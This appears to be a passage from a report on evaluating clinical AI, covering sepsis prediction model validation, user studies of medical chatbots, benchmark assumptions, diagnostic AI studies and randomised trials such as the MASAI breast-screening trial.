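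Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital than sepsis that develops there. That would explain the higher AUROCs at Emory and MetroHealth, where most cases began in the emergency department. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large specialist centres, whose patients were sicker and stayed longer.

A more practical problem is that one hospital's threshold may not suit another. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer than 60% with Emory's threshold of 37. The score isn't a probability, so a score of 37 doesn't mean a 37% risk, and a hospital can't choose a sensible threshold without looking at its own data.

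All four health systems had retrained the model on their own patients before switching it on. The study therefore tested four related models, each on later patients from the organisation that had trained it, and can't show how Epic's model would perform without local retraining. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, gives some indication. It tested the model without local retraining at three hospitals in the Boston area and found an AUROC of 0.86 when scoring each stay once.

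### The patients and cases that drop out

Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases.

The 60% sensitivity applies only to the cases that remained after the exclusions. If the excluded cases count as missed, it falls to about 42% at Michigan (0.60 × 0.699) and 54% at Emory. Counting them this way may exaggerate the harm, because someone who meets the criteria within an hour of arrival is often so obviously ill that staff don't need an alert. A hospital should still know that the model may give no usable warning for up to three in ten of its sepsis patients.

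The researchers' version of Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis the doctors never treated counts as not having sepsis. If the model correctly flagged that patient, the study would record a false alarm, even though these are the patients an early-warning system could help most.

Live alerts can distort the results in the other direction. Doctors at the four sites could see version 2's alerts, which may have prompted some of them to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the sepsis definition, so an alert could have helped a patient meet the definition, making the prediction count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, which is reassuring, but the sites had already been using version 1's alerts, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without alerts.

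### Scoring the stay or scoring each prediction

A patient who spends four days in hospital gets 384 scores, one every 15 minutes. Researchers have to decide how to turn these scores into a single assessment of the model.

The usual method evaluates the model once per hospital stay. The model gets credit for a sepsis case if any of its scores before onset exceeded the threshold. Suppose a patient's score passes the threshold on Monday morning but soon drops, and the patient develops sepsis on Thursday night. This method counts that as a success with more than three days' warning. A nurse who examined the patient on Monday and found nothing wrong would probably call it a false alarm.

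The alternative is to judge every prediction by what happens within a fixed time, called the horizon. With a 4-hour horizon, all of Monday's high scores are false positives. Wong and colleagues reported results for both methods at the same thresholds.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, 4-hour horizon | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| PPV, 4-hour horizon | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
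| Evaluations per true case, 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Evaluations per true case, 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Evaluations per true case, rest of stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

An evaluation here means one high score that someone would have to check. The 69 evaluations at Michigan may come from fewer than 69 patients, because a patient whose score stays high for three hours counts as 12 evaluations. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for a set period, such as 8 hours. Doing so greatly reduced the number of alerts in the study, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

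Tuttle and colleagues found a much larger gap between the two methods. They applied both to the same 31,951 stays, with a threshold of 25 and an 8-hour horizon. Scoring by stay gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. Scoring by prediction gave an AUROC of 0.62 and a PPV of 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. When they simulated silencing further alerts for 8 hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm can silence a later alert that would have come just before sepsis.

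They argue that scoring by stay overstates the model's performance in two ways. It doesn't count false alarms that a sepsis patient sets off days before the illness begins. It also compares long stays with short ones. Patients with sepsis stayed a median of 6.8 days, while those without it stayed a median of 4.7 hours and had little time to trigger a false alarm.

Their 0.62 probably underestimates how well the model would perform at a hospital that has retrained it. They started counting two hours after admission, but much of the sepsis began early, when patients may be easiest for the model to tell apart. They also averaged the results hour by hour, which left out any benefit from the model giving higher scores at times when sepsis is more common. Performance fell less for the retrained models. With an 8-hour horizon, Dutta and colleagues' AUROC fell only from 0.89 to 0.84.

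The better method depends on how the hospital uses the model. If a sepsis team reviews a list of patients each morning, it matters whether a listed patient develops sepsis at some point in the stay, and four to eight reviews per case is manageable. The 4-hour figures are closer to what a nurse will experience when an alert interrupts their work and implies that the patient needs attention now.

### Three definitions and three AUROCs

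Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, after retraining it on earlier patients there. No clinician saw the scores, so alerts couldn't have influenced the labels. The researchers then applied three official definitions of sepsis to the same patients and scores.

| Definition | Main use | Share with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC | PPV at a balanced threshold |
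|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 5.8 hours | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 4.1 hours | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 1.7 hours | 0.85 | 5.9% |

SEP-1 requires organ dysfunction and at least two signs of inflammation, such as an abnormal temperature or heart rate. The model uses vital signs directly, so patients who meet this definition should be fairly easy to identify. The Adult Sepsis Event requires organ dysfunction and sustained antibiotic treatment, and it places onset much earlier, so the model has less information. These differences are plausible reasons for the gap between 0.94 and 0.85, although the study didn't test them separately.

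The model had its highest AUROC under the SEP-1 definition but its highest PPV under Sepsis-3. Sepsis-3 cases were more than twice as common as SEP-1 cases, so a flagged patient was more likely to meet the Sepsis-3 definition. A vendor could therefore advertise the AUROC under SEP-1 and the PPV under Sepsis-3 without changing the model.

The choice of patients mattered even more than the definition. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Sepsis was presumably easy to rule out in many of them, such as someone with a sprained ankle. Among patients ill enough to be admitted, 10% had sepsis, and the rest often had abnormal results for other reasons. This is the spectrum effect again, and a hospital that wants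 alerts for its wards should expect an AUROC closer to 0.75.

The AUROC also fell to 0.75 when the researchers used only scores from before the first lactate order. I doubt this is the label leakage that undermined version 1, although it looks similar.

The other evidence suggests a different cause. Precision, averaged over all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the same analysis, which would be odd if the model had only lost useful information. The rise would make sense if the analysis kept mainly patients who had a lactate test at some point, since they are sicker, more alike and more likely to have sepsis. Using only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order didn't lower the Sepsis-3 AUROC. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off to the first lactate, culture or antibiotic order, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Version 2 seems to depend much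 less on doctors' suspicions than version 1 did.

### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Since November 2018, Duke University has used its own model, Sepsis Watch, a neural network trained on Duke patients from 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues) tested the model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. At 60% sensitivity, the PPV ranged from 16% to 24% and the average warning time from 3.4 to 4.9 hours.

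These are good results for a model that moved from a university hospital to a community system, and the four departments differed little. They don't show that Sepsis Watch is better than Epic's version 2, because almost every choice in the study differed:

- Valan and colleagues used Duke's own definition of sepsis, which requires two signs of inflammation, a blood culture and organ damage. It resembles SEP-1, under which Epic's model reached 0.94.
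- They included only patients who came through an emergency department, and only the first 36 hours of each visit.
- They counted an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours. This is stricter than scoring by stay.
- They silenced the model for 8 hours after each alert, so their PPV isn't comparable with the 12-hour PPV of 0.03 to 0.05 for Epic's model, which counts every high score.

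Of the four sites, the department with the highest AUROC, 0.960, also had the lowest PPV, 16%. Ranking the sites by AUROC would therefore have put the one with the least trustworthy alerts first.

The paper's workload estimates also need checking. At 60% sensitivity, it reports 7, 3, 1 and 1 alerts a day at the four departments, or 12 in total. But 6,920 sepsis cases over two years is about 9.5 a day, and finding 60% of them with a PPV of about 23% would take roughly 25 alerts a day, about twice the published total. A hospital would want to resolve this discrepancy before using the estimates to plan how many nurses it needs to answer alerts.

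### What to ask a vendor

A hospital that is considering a sepsis model could send the vendor these questions before it agrees to a trial.

1. **Which definition of sepsis did you use, and when does sepsis begin under it?** The hospital should ask for results under the definition it uses for its own reporting, with the number of cases. If the labels came from billing codes, it should ask for a sample that doctors have checked against full records.

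2. **Which inputs depend on what clinicians have already done?** The vendor should list every order, treatment and test request that the model uses, and give the accuracy before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis. It should also say whether that analysis kept the same patients, so that a change in case mix doesn't get mistaken for leakage.

3. **Who is missing from the results?** The answer should cover patients with no score, patients with sepsis on arrival and patients with very short stays. The hospital can then recalculate the sensitivity with the excluded cases counted as missed.

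4. **How does the model perform on the wards where we'll use it?** An overall figure that includes thousands of minor emergency visits doesn't answer this. In the Mass General Brigham data, a threshold of 18 was the best balanced for patients admitted from the emergency department. Out of 1,000 such patients, about 357 would reach it. Around 70 of them would have sepsis and 287 wouldn't, and the model would miss about 30 other cases.

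5. **How many alerts will each nurse or doctor get in a shift?** The vendor should calculate this with the hospital's own patient numbers, threshold and silencing rule, and say how many of the alerts precede sepsis by 4 and by 12 hours. Someone should also ask what staff are meant to do when an alert goes off and they can find nothing wrong.

6. **Which version are we buying, and what will you retrain it on?** *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* warns of feedback loops, in which alerts prompt treatment for patients who never develop sepsis and the treatment then enters the records used for retraining. A hospital that already has sepsis alerts should ask how the vendor will deal with this. It should also insist on a silent run of the retrained model before anyone sees its scores.

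7. **Has the alert improved anything for patients?** Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggests a benefit from Epic's model. The odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alert came in. But the researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are looking harder for sepsis tend to record milder cases. Adding mild cases lowers the death rate among recorded patients even if the alert saves nobody.

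## Testing language models with the people who will use them

A sepsis model gets its information from the medical record, but a chatbot for patients has only what the user types. It can affect the user's health only through what the user does after reading the reply. Question-answering benchmarks leave out both the user's description of the problem and the user's response to the advice. A doctor usually writes the question with every fact needed to answer it, the model replies once, and a marker scores the reply. In the six public benchmarks that Rajkomar and colleagues examined, 95% of the mental-health queries and 91% of those about hormones and metabolism were single messages, with no follow-up questions.

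*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's own account of a problem and a case that is ready for a diagnosis. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history matched their final diagnosis in 66 cases. A benchmark that supplies the full history therefore leaves much of the diagnostic work untested.

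### A randomised study with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how language models' performance changes when people use them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each scenario.

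The participants were 1,298 adults in the UK. Each responded to up to two scenarios as if they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list. Three groups used a chat window connected to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses.

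| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Fewer than 34.5% of the participants using a model named a relevant condition, although the models alone did so in 94.9% of cases on average. The control group, who had no model, had 1.76 times the odds of doing so as the participants with one. If 34% of the people with a model succeeded, those odds imply that about 48% of the people without one did. The paper's abstract is therefore too generous when it describes the participants using a model as no better than the control group.

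The groups did equally well at choosing a course of action. About 43% of all responses were correct, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Adding users lowered accuracy less here, from an average of 56% for the models alone to at most 44%, and for Llama 3 the drop could have been due to chance. The models' own errors also mattered a great deal, since a user who passed on every fact and followed the advice exactly would still have chosen wrongly more than 40% of the time.

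### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. One user given the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models also made mistakes of their own. Two gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Two others focused their response on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In a single conversation, one model recommended that a user in Britain call a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

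Two people using GPT-4o described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Bean and colleagues present the two messages as very similar, but only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. A doctor would have asked the first person how the headache started, and the other symptoms would have worried the doctor anyway.

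Even when a model mentioned the right condition, the user often didn't pick it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that users listed at the end, 39% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. This isn't entirely the users' fault, since a list with one good suggestion and two bad ones is hard to use without medical training.

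### Cheaper tests that missed the problem

Studies with people are slow, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two faster tests would have predicted their results. For one, they picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, the medical exam benchmark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20% on the scenario itself. Alaa and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between MedQA and hospital notes, but their study had no users.

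The other test replaced the participants with a language model. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge and consulted each of the three models, in 300 conversations altogether. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right course of action 57% of the time, both well above the human results. They also behaved far too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose correctly in all ten runs or wrongly in all ten.

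Simulated patients' scores were of little use for predicting which scenarios people would find harder. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher on average at choosing a course of action, and no higher at naming conditions. A newer model might imitate patients better, but someone would have to check it against real people before relying on it.

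### Acted symptoms and old models

The participants weren't ill, and it is unclear whether this improved or worsened the results. A scenario written by doctors describes the symptoms more clearly than most patients could, which should help. But a real patient can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, such as whether it hurts to press on the stomach, so role-play could hide the benefit of a model that asks good questions. People with chest pain at home are also more frightened, and probably more motivated, than participants who were paid £2.25 to role-play.

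The study also used only ten scenarios, all involving common conditions. Its 600 responses per group allow a quite precise estimate of performance on those ten, but provide much less evidence about other illnesses.

The study's most serious limitation is its age. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now far behind the best available. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether the people using them will do better too.

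Tests of 2026 models only partly answer the question. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, partly to advise the public on how soon to see a clinician, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* evaluated that advice. (Triage means sorting patients by urgency.) According to the news report *ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study*, the chatbot said care could wait in more than half of the cases that doctors would have sent to an emergency department.

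Part of that failure may come from how the researchers prompted the models. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 17 scenarios. Average accuracy was 63.6% with exam-style instructions and 70.1% with messages written the way a patient might write them. An exam format can therefore underestimate how well a model would do with patients, as well as overestimate it. But the study had no human users, so it couldn't measure the effect of people forgetting a symptom or ignoring the advice.

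*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) tested systems that use GPT-5.6 models by having 101 volunteers do a psychiatric interview with an AI. The study compared two ways of running the interview and had no group without AI, so it can't show whether people are better off with a chatbot than with a search engine.

### Breaking down the fall from 95% to 34%

To close the gap, a developer needs to know where the losses occur. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues reanalysed Bean and colleagues' data, changing one feature of the test at a time.

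| Test | Relevant condition named | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor-written case, one message | 95% | – |
| Patient-written question, one message | 83% | 12 |
| Patient-written questions, full conversation | 64% | 19 |
| Participant's own final answer | 34% | 30 |

They call the first two changes task assumptions, because anyone with a sample of real conversations can test them. The last is an outcome assumption, and testing it requires data on what people do after the conversation, which question-and-answer sets don't contain. By this count, better benchmarks could account for 31 of the 61 points, and accounting for the other 30 requires studies with users.

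The split between 12 and 19 points depends on the order in which the researchers made the changes. If they had introduced conversation first and kept the doctor-written cases, the model would already have had all the facts in the opening message. A longer conversation might therefore have done little harm, lowering the score only to a hypothetical 90%. Switching to patients' own wording would then have lowered it to 64%.

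| | Wording first | Conversation first |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from patients' wording | 12 points | 26 points |
| Loss from conversation | 19 points | 5 points |
| Total | 31 points | 31 points |

A developer using the left-hand column would work on conversation first, while one using the right-hand column would start with understanding patients' wording. Both columns are correct, because the two problems make each other worse. A conversation matters most when the first message is incomplete. One remedy is to average the losses over every possible order, which here gives 19 points for wording and 12 for conversation, the reverse of the published shares. Raman and colleagues accept that the order matters and offer their figures only as a rough guide to what to test first.

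They add that the task assumptions account for 31 points in total whatever the order, but this holds only if the user's decision comes last. Researchers could instead show people the model's reply to the doctor-written case and ask them to decide. If 70% then named a relevant condition, the decision would account for 25 points of the gap and everything else for 36.

Bean and colleagues counted how often a model mentioned a relevant condition at any point in a conversation, and their three figures average about 69%. Using 69% instead of 64% would shift 5 points of the loss from the conversation to the user's decision. Developers still have some control over that last step, because a model that gave one clear and correct answer instead of several possibilities would probably reduce the loss there.

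### A BenchmarkCard for a triage chatbot

Raman and colleagues propose that designers publish a BenchmarkCard with each benchmark. This short document lists the benchmark's assumptions about how people will use a model. The designers complete the card once, and anyone considering a model then adds a column on whether each assumption holds in their own setting.

Suppose a health centre wants a chatbot on its website that advises patients to call an ambulance, go to an emergency department, book an urgent appointment, book a routine one or look after themselves. The vendor reports a score of 88% on a benchmark of 500 written cases. The completed card might look like this:

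| Question | Designers' answer | Does it hold at the health centre? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the intended use? | Sorting cases into five levels of urgency | Partly. Patients will also bring several problems at once |
| Who wrote the examples? | Six emergency doctors | No. Patients will write their own messages, some in a second language |
| Do the examples contain all the information needed? | Yes | No. Patients won't always know which symptoms matter |
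| Is each example one message or a conversation? | One message | No. The chatbot will ask questions |
| Is the model's output the final decision? | Yes | No. The patient decides, perhaps after asking a relative |
| What outcome does the score measure? | Agreement with the doctors' level of urgency | No. The centre wants patients to get the right care in time |

So many answers of "no" show that the 88% is weak evidence for this use and suggest what to test next, but they don't prove that the chatbot is unsafe. Raman and colleagues recommend going in stages, starting with the assumptions that are cheap to test. The centre could collect a few hundred real messages from consenting patients, have doctors label them, and see how the score changes. If it fell from 88% to 85% with patients' wording and then to 65% in full conversations, the vendor should improve how the chatbot handles conversations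 before anyone pays for a study of patients' decisions.

Raman and colleagues haven't tested whether the cards lead to better choices. Their example questions also don't cover case mix, so the centre should add the ages of the patients in the benchmark and the share of cases that were emergencies.

### Models that gather their own information

Researchers had already seen that exam scores could fail to carry over to real cases, even when no patient was using the model. In 2024, Hager and colleagues compared models' results on medical licensing exams with their diagnoses of real patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. Raman and colleagues report that performance fell by up to 15%. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because later models have done much better on real hospital cases.

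In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, researchers from Harvard and Boston's Beth Israel Deaconess hospital tested OpenAI's o1-preview on records from the hospital's emergency department. The model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). There were 76 patients, according to M3 Global Research, so the difference is about nine people. The model dates from 2024, and current ones are stronger. But hospital staff had already questioned the patients and recorded their answers, so the study didn't test whether the model could have obtained the same information.

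The strongest evidence that models can gather information for themselves comes from Microsoft. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or AI system starts with a short summary and has to ask for everything else, including test results. A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, holds the full case and reveals a finding only when asked for it.

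*Science* published the later results for Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main figures:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | – |

These differences are large. The emergency cases matter more for everyday practice, because a journal chooses its cases partly for being unusual. A cost-saving version of the system still got 81% of the hard cases right, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems it was compared with.

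The study largely closes two of the gaps on the BenchmarkCard, because the system started with an incomplete case and had to decide what to ask over many steps. It shows that AI systems can diagnose well even when a doctor hasn't already collected the facts. It also suggests that a chatbot built to ask questions could avoid some of the failures that Bean and colleagues saw.

The test still doesn't capture how patients describe their symptoms, because the gatekeeper answered from a written record. A patient might misunderstand the question, forget when the pain started or be too embarrassed to answer. The trial with the public showed that simulated patients can be a poor guide to how real ones behave. This matters less if a doctor will use the system, since a doctor can examine the patient and report the findings accurately.

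The simulation also left out the user's decision. It compared MAI-DxO with individual physicians, but not with specialist teams or physicians using MAI-DxO. Bean and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors with a language model did only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. The system could therefore score 83% by itself but be of much less benefit to a doctor who consults it. The simulation also couldn't measure whether treatment improved or patients recovered.

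Microsoft is planning a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. This would test the system with real patients' answers, but it would show how people act on the advice only if the researchers also record what doctors and patients do next.

### A protocol for the triage chatbot

The health centre's chatbot needs to be tested with people before it advises patients it could harm. The study could begin with acted scenarios, as Bean and colleagues' did, and move to real patients only if the results are good.

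Participants should resemble the people who will use the chatbot, including older patients, people who rarely go online and people whose first language isn't English. Bean and colleagues recruited English speakers through an online panel, so their participants were probably more comfortable with computers than many patients. Each person in the new study would work through two scenarios, one an emergency and one not. Recorded scenarios would be better than written ones because participants couldn't paste the doctors' wording into the chat.

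The scenarios need to be chosen as carefully as the participants. Some could be built from incidents in which patients received the wrong triage advice, as in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*. Records from existing services would show what people ask about. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 completed sessions on a public symptom checker. Those records can't show whether a questionnaire or a chatbot works better, because users chose which one to use.

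A computer should assign people at random to the chatbot or to their usual sources of advice. Those sources now often include other chatbots and AI summaries in search results, which were less common when Bean and colleagues ran their study. The team should allow and record their use, since the centre needs to know whether its chatbot improves on what patients already do. If money allows, a third group could read the model's answer to the doctor-written case without a conversation. Comparing the three groups would show how much of any failure comes from the conversation and how much from people's decisions.

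The people scoring participants' answers shouldn't know who had the chatbot, even though the participants will. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, two psychologists assessed each interview without knowing which version of the system had conducted it, and the team applied its exclusion rules before comparing any results. The new study should also keep everyone whose chatbot fails, because a patient whose chatbot freezes still has to decide what to do. Bean and colleagues replaced 98 participants because a model didn't respond in time, which made sense for comparing models.

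The main outcome should be whether the person chooses a course of action that matches the level of urgency doctors agreed on beforehand. The team should report underestimates and overestimates of urgency separately, because staying at home with a bleed on the brain is much worse than seeing a GP about a cold. Naming the right condition matters less, since someone can choose the right service without knowing the diagnosis.

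Satisfaction and trust are poor substitutes for evidence of what people do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that research on self-triage relied largely on what people said they intended to do rather than what they did. In the later stage with real patients, the centre could check its records to see which service each person used over the following week. During that stage, a clinician should review the chatbot's advice before the patient acts on it.

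**Sample size.** For a comparison of two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

responses per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected shares of correct choices without and with the chatbot. Bean and colleagues' 43% is a reasonable starting point for p₁. A review cited in the study of triage incidents found that laypeople were right 47% to 62% of the time, but using a value from that range would barely change the answer.

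| Aim | Assumption | Responses per group |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a 10-point improvement | 43% correct without the chatbot | About 390 |
| Detect a 5-point improvement | 43% correct without the chatbot | About 1,550 |
| Rule out a 5-point rise in underestimated emergencies | 20% underestimated in both groups | About 1,000, all to emergency scenarios |

The last row uses the same multiplier, with the 5-point limit in place of the difference. The 20% is a guess that a pilot study should replace. Each participant would have one emergency scenario, so ruling out that much harm would take about 1,000 people per group. They would give 2,000 responses, which is also enough to detect a 5-point improvement, even after a modest allowance because two answers from one person tend to be alike.

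More participants can't make up for too few scenarios. Suppose the chatbot's benefit varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With ten scenarios, the estimate of the average benefit across all similar scenarios would have a margin of error of about 9 points in either direction, however many people took part. With 40 scenarios, the margin would be about 5 points.

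Allowing for one person in ten to drop out, the two groups together would need about 2,200 people. Paying each of them £2.25, as Bean and colleagues did, would cost about £5,000, although older patients and people who rarely go online would cost more to recruit. A single health centre would struggle to find so many people, so it would be reasonable to expect the vendor to run the study across several centres and publish the results before selling the chatbot.

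## Trials, regulatory clearance and monitoring in use

A model can pass external validation and still fail to benefit patients, because validation usually compares its output with the records of patients treated without it. Later stages of testing can show what happens once staff see the output.

| Stage | What happens | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Silent evaluation | The model runs on live patients, but staff don't see its output | Whether it works on data as they arrive, and how many alerts it would raise |
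| Small early use | A few clinicians use it under close supervision | Whether people understand the output and what they do with it |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients or clinicians get the model | Whether the model changes what happens to patients |
| Monitoring | The model is in routine use and someone keeps checking it | Whether the results last |

Silent evaluation catches faults that tests on old records miss. A hospital database may list a blood result under the time when a nurse took the sample, although the laboratory reported it two hours later. A model tested on those records gets the result two hours earlier than it would on the ward. *RESPClinBench* (2026), a benchmark for lung specialists, advises hospitals to begin with silent or simulated use, test the exact version and settings they intend to use, and validate again after every update.

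A silent run can't show whether anyone will see an alert or whether nurses will believe it. Early use can, but it involves too few patients to measure outcomes. If 2% of patients normally come to harm, we would expect four cases in a pilot with 200 patients, and a fall to two could easily be chance. Comparing a whole hospital before and after it introduces the model gives larger numbers, but staffing, seasons and record-keeping change too. A large enough randomised trial addresses both problems.

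### Breast screening in Sweden

In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, accuracy improved and the result for patients was reassuring. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main outcome. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two screening methods between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two readers and helped radiologists spot cancers.

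They then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
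| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method isn't worse than the old one by more than a set margin, here 20%. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The upper end is just inside the margin, so the trial succeeded, but it didn't show that AI lowers the rate. ecancer nevertheless reported that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

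The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, a difference of nearly 80. They also imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, only about 11 fewer. Many of the other extra cancers found with AI would probably have been found at a later screening, and some of those women may benefit from earlier treatment. But some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up is too short to tell.

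Even so, this is good evidence for using the software. Radiologists had less reading to do, and not many more cancers were missed. There are also few steps between the reading and the outcome. A radiologist who sees a suspicious area can recall the woman for tests, which the programme is set up to provide. In the chest X-ray trial, by contrast, reports came faster but patients had the same long wait for a CT scan.

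### Advice for health workers in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a language model at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers, who have three years of training, questioned each patient and wrote a care plan. The model commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. A physician then examined the same patient, decided on the treatment, and later rated the worker's plans from before and after the model's comments without being told which was which.

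The workers said that the advice helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients. But the physicians saw little improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the advice lowered that share by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. With the advice, the plans left out needed medicines 2.5 percentage points less often, but they included more tests that the physicians thought useless.

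The researchers also offered laboratory tests for three common conditions to patients with relevant symptoms, so they could check the workers' decisions against more reliable evidence than opinion. In the table, a needless test is one the worker ordered for a patient who had no symptoms of the condition or tested negative. A missed case is a patient who tested positive but for whom the worker ordered no test.

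| | Needless tests, before advice | Needless tests, after advice | Missed cases, before advice | Missed cases, after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 52.2% | 48.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Urinary infection | 7.1% | 10.7% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Anaemia | 8.2% | 13.4% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

None of the changes in missed cases was larger than chance could explain. The workers ordered 27 extra anaemia tests after the advice, and one was positive. About 11% of the patients in that comparison had anaemia, so testing 27 of them at random would have found about three cases on average. It would have found one or none about a fifth of the time, so the model wasn't clearly worse than chance, but nothing suggests it directed the tests to patients more likely to have anaemia.

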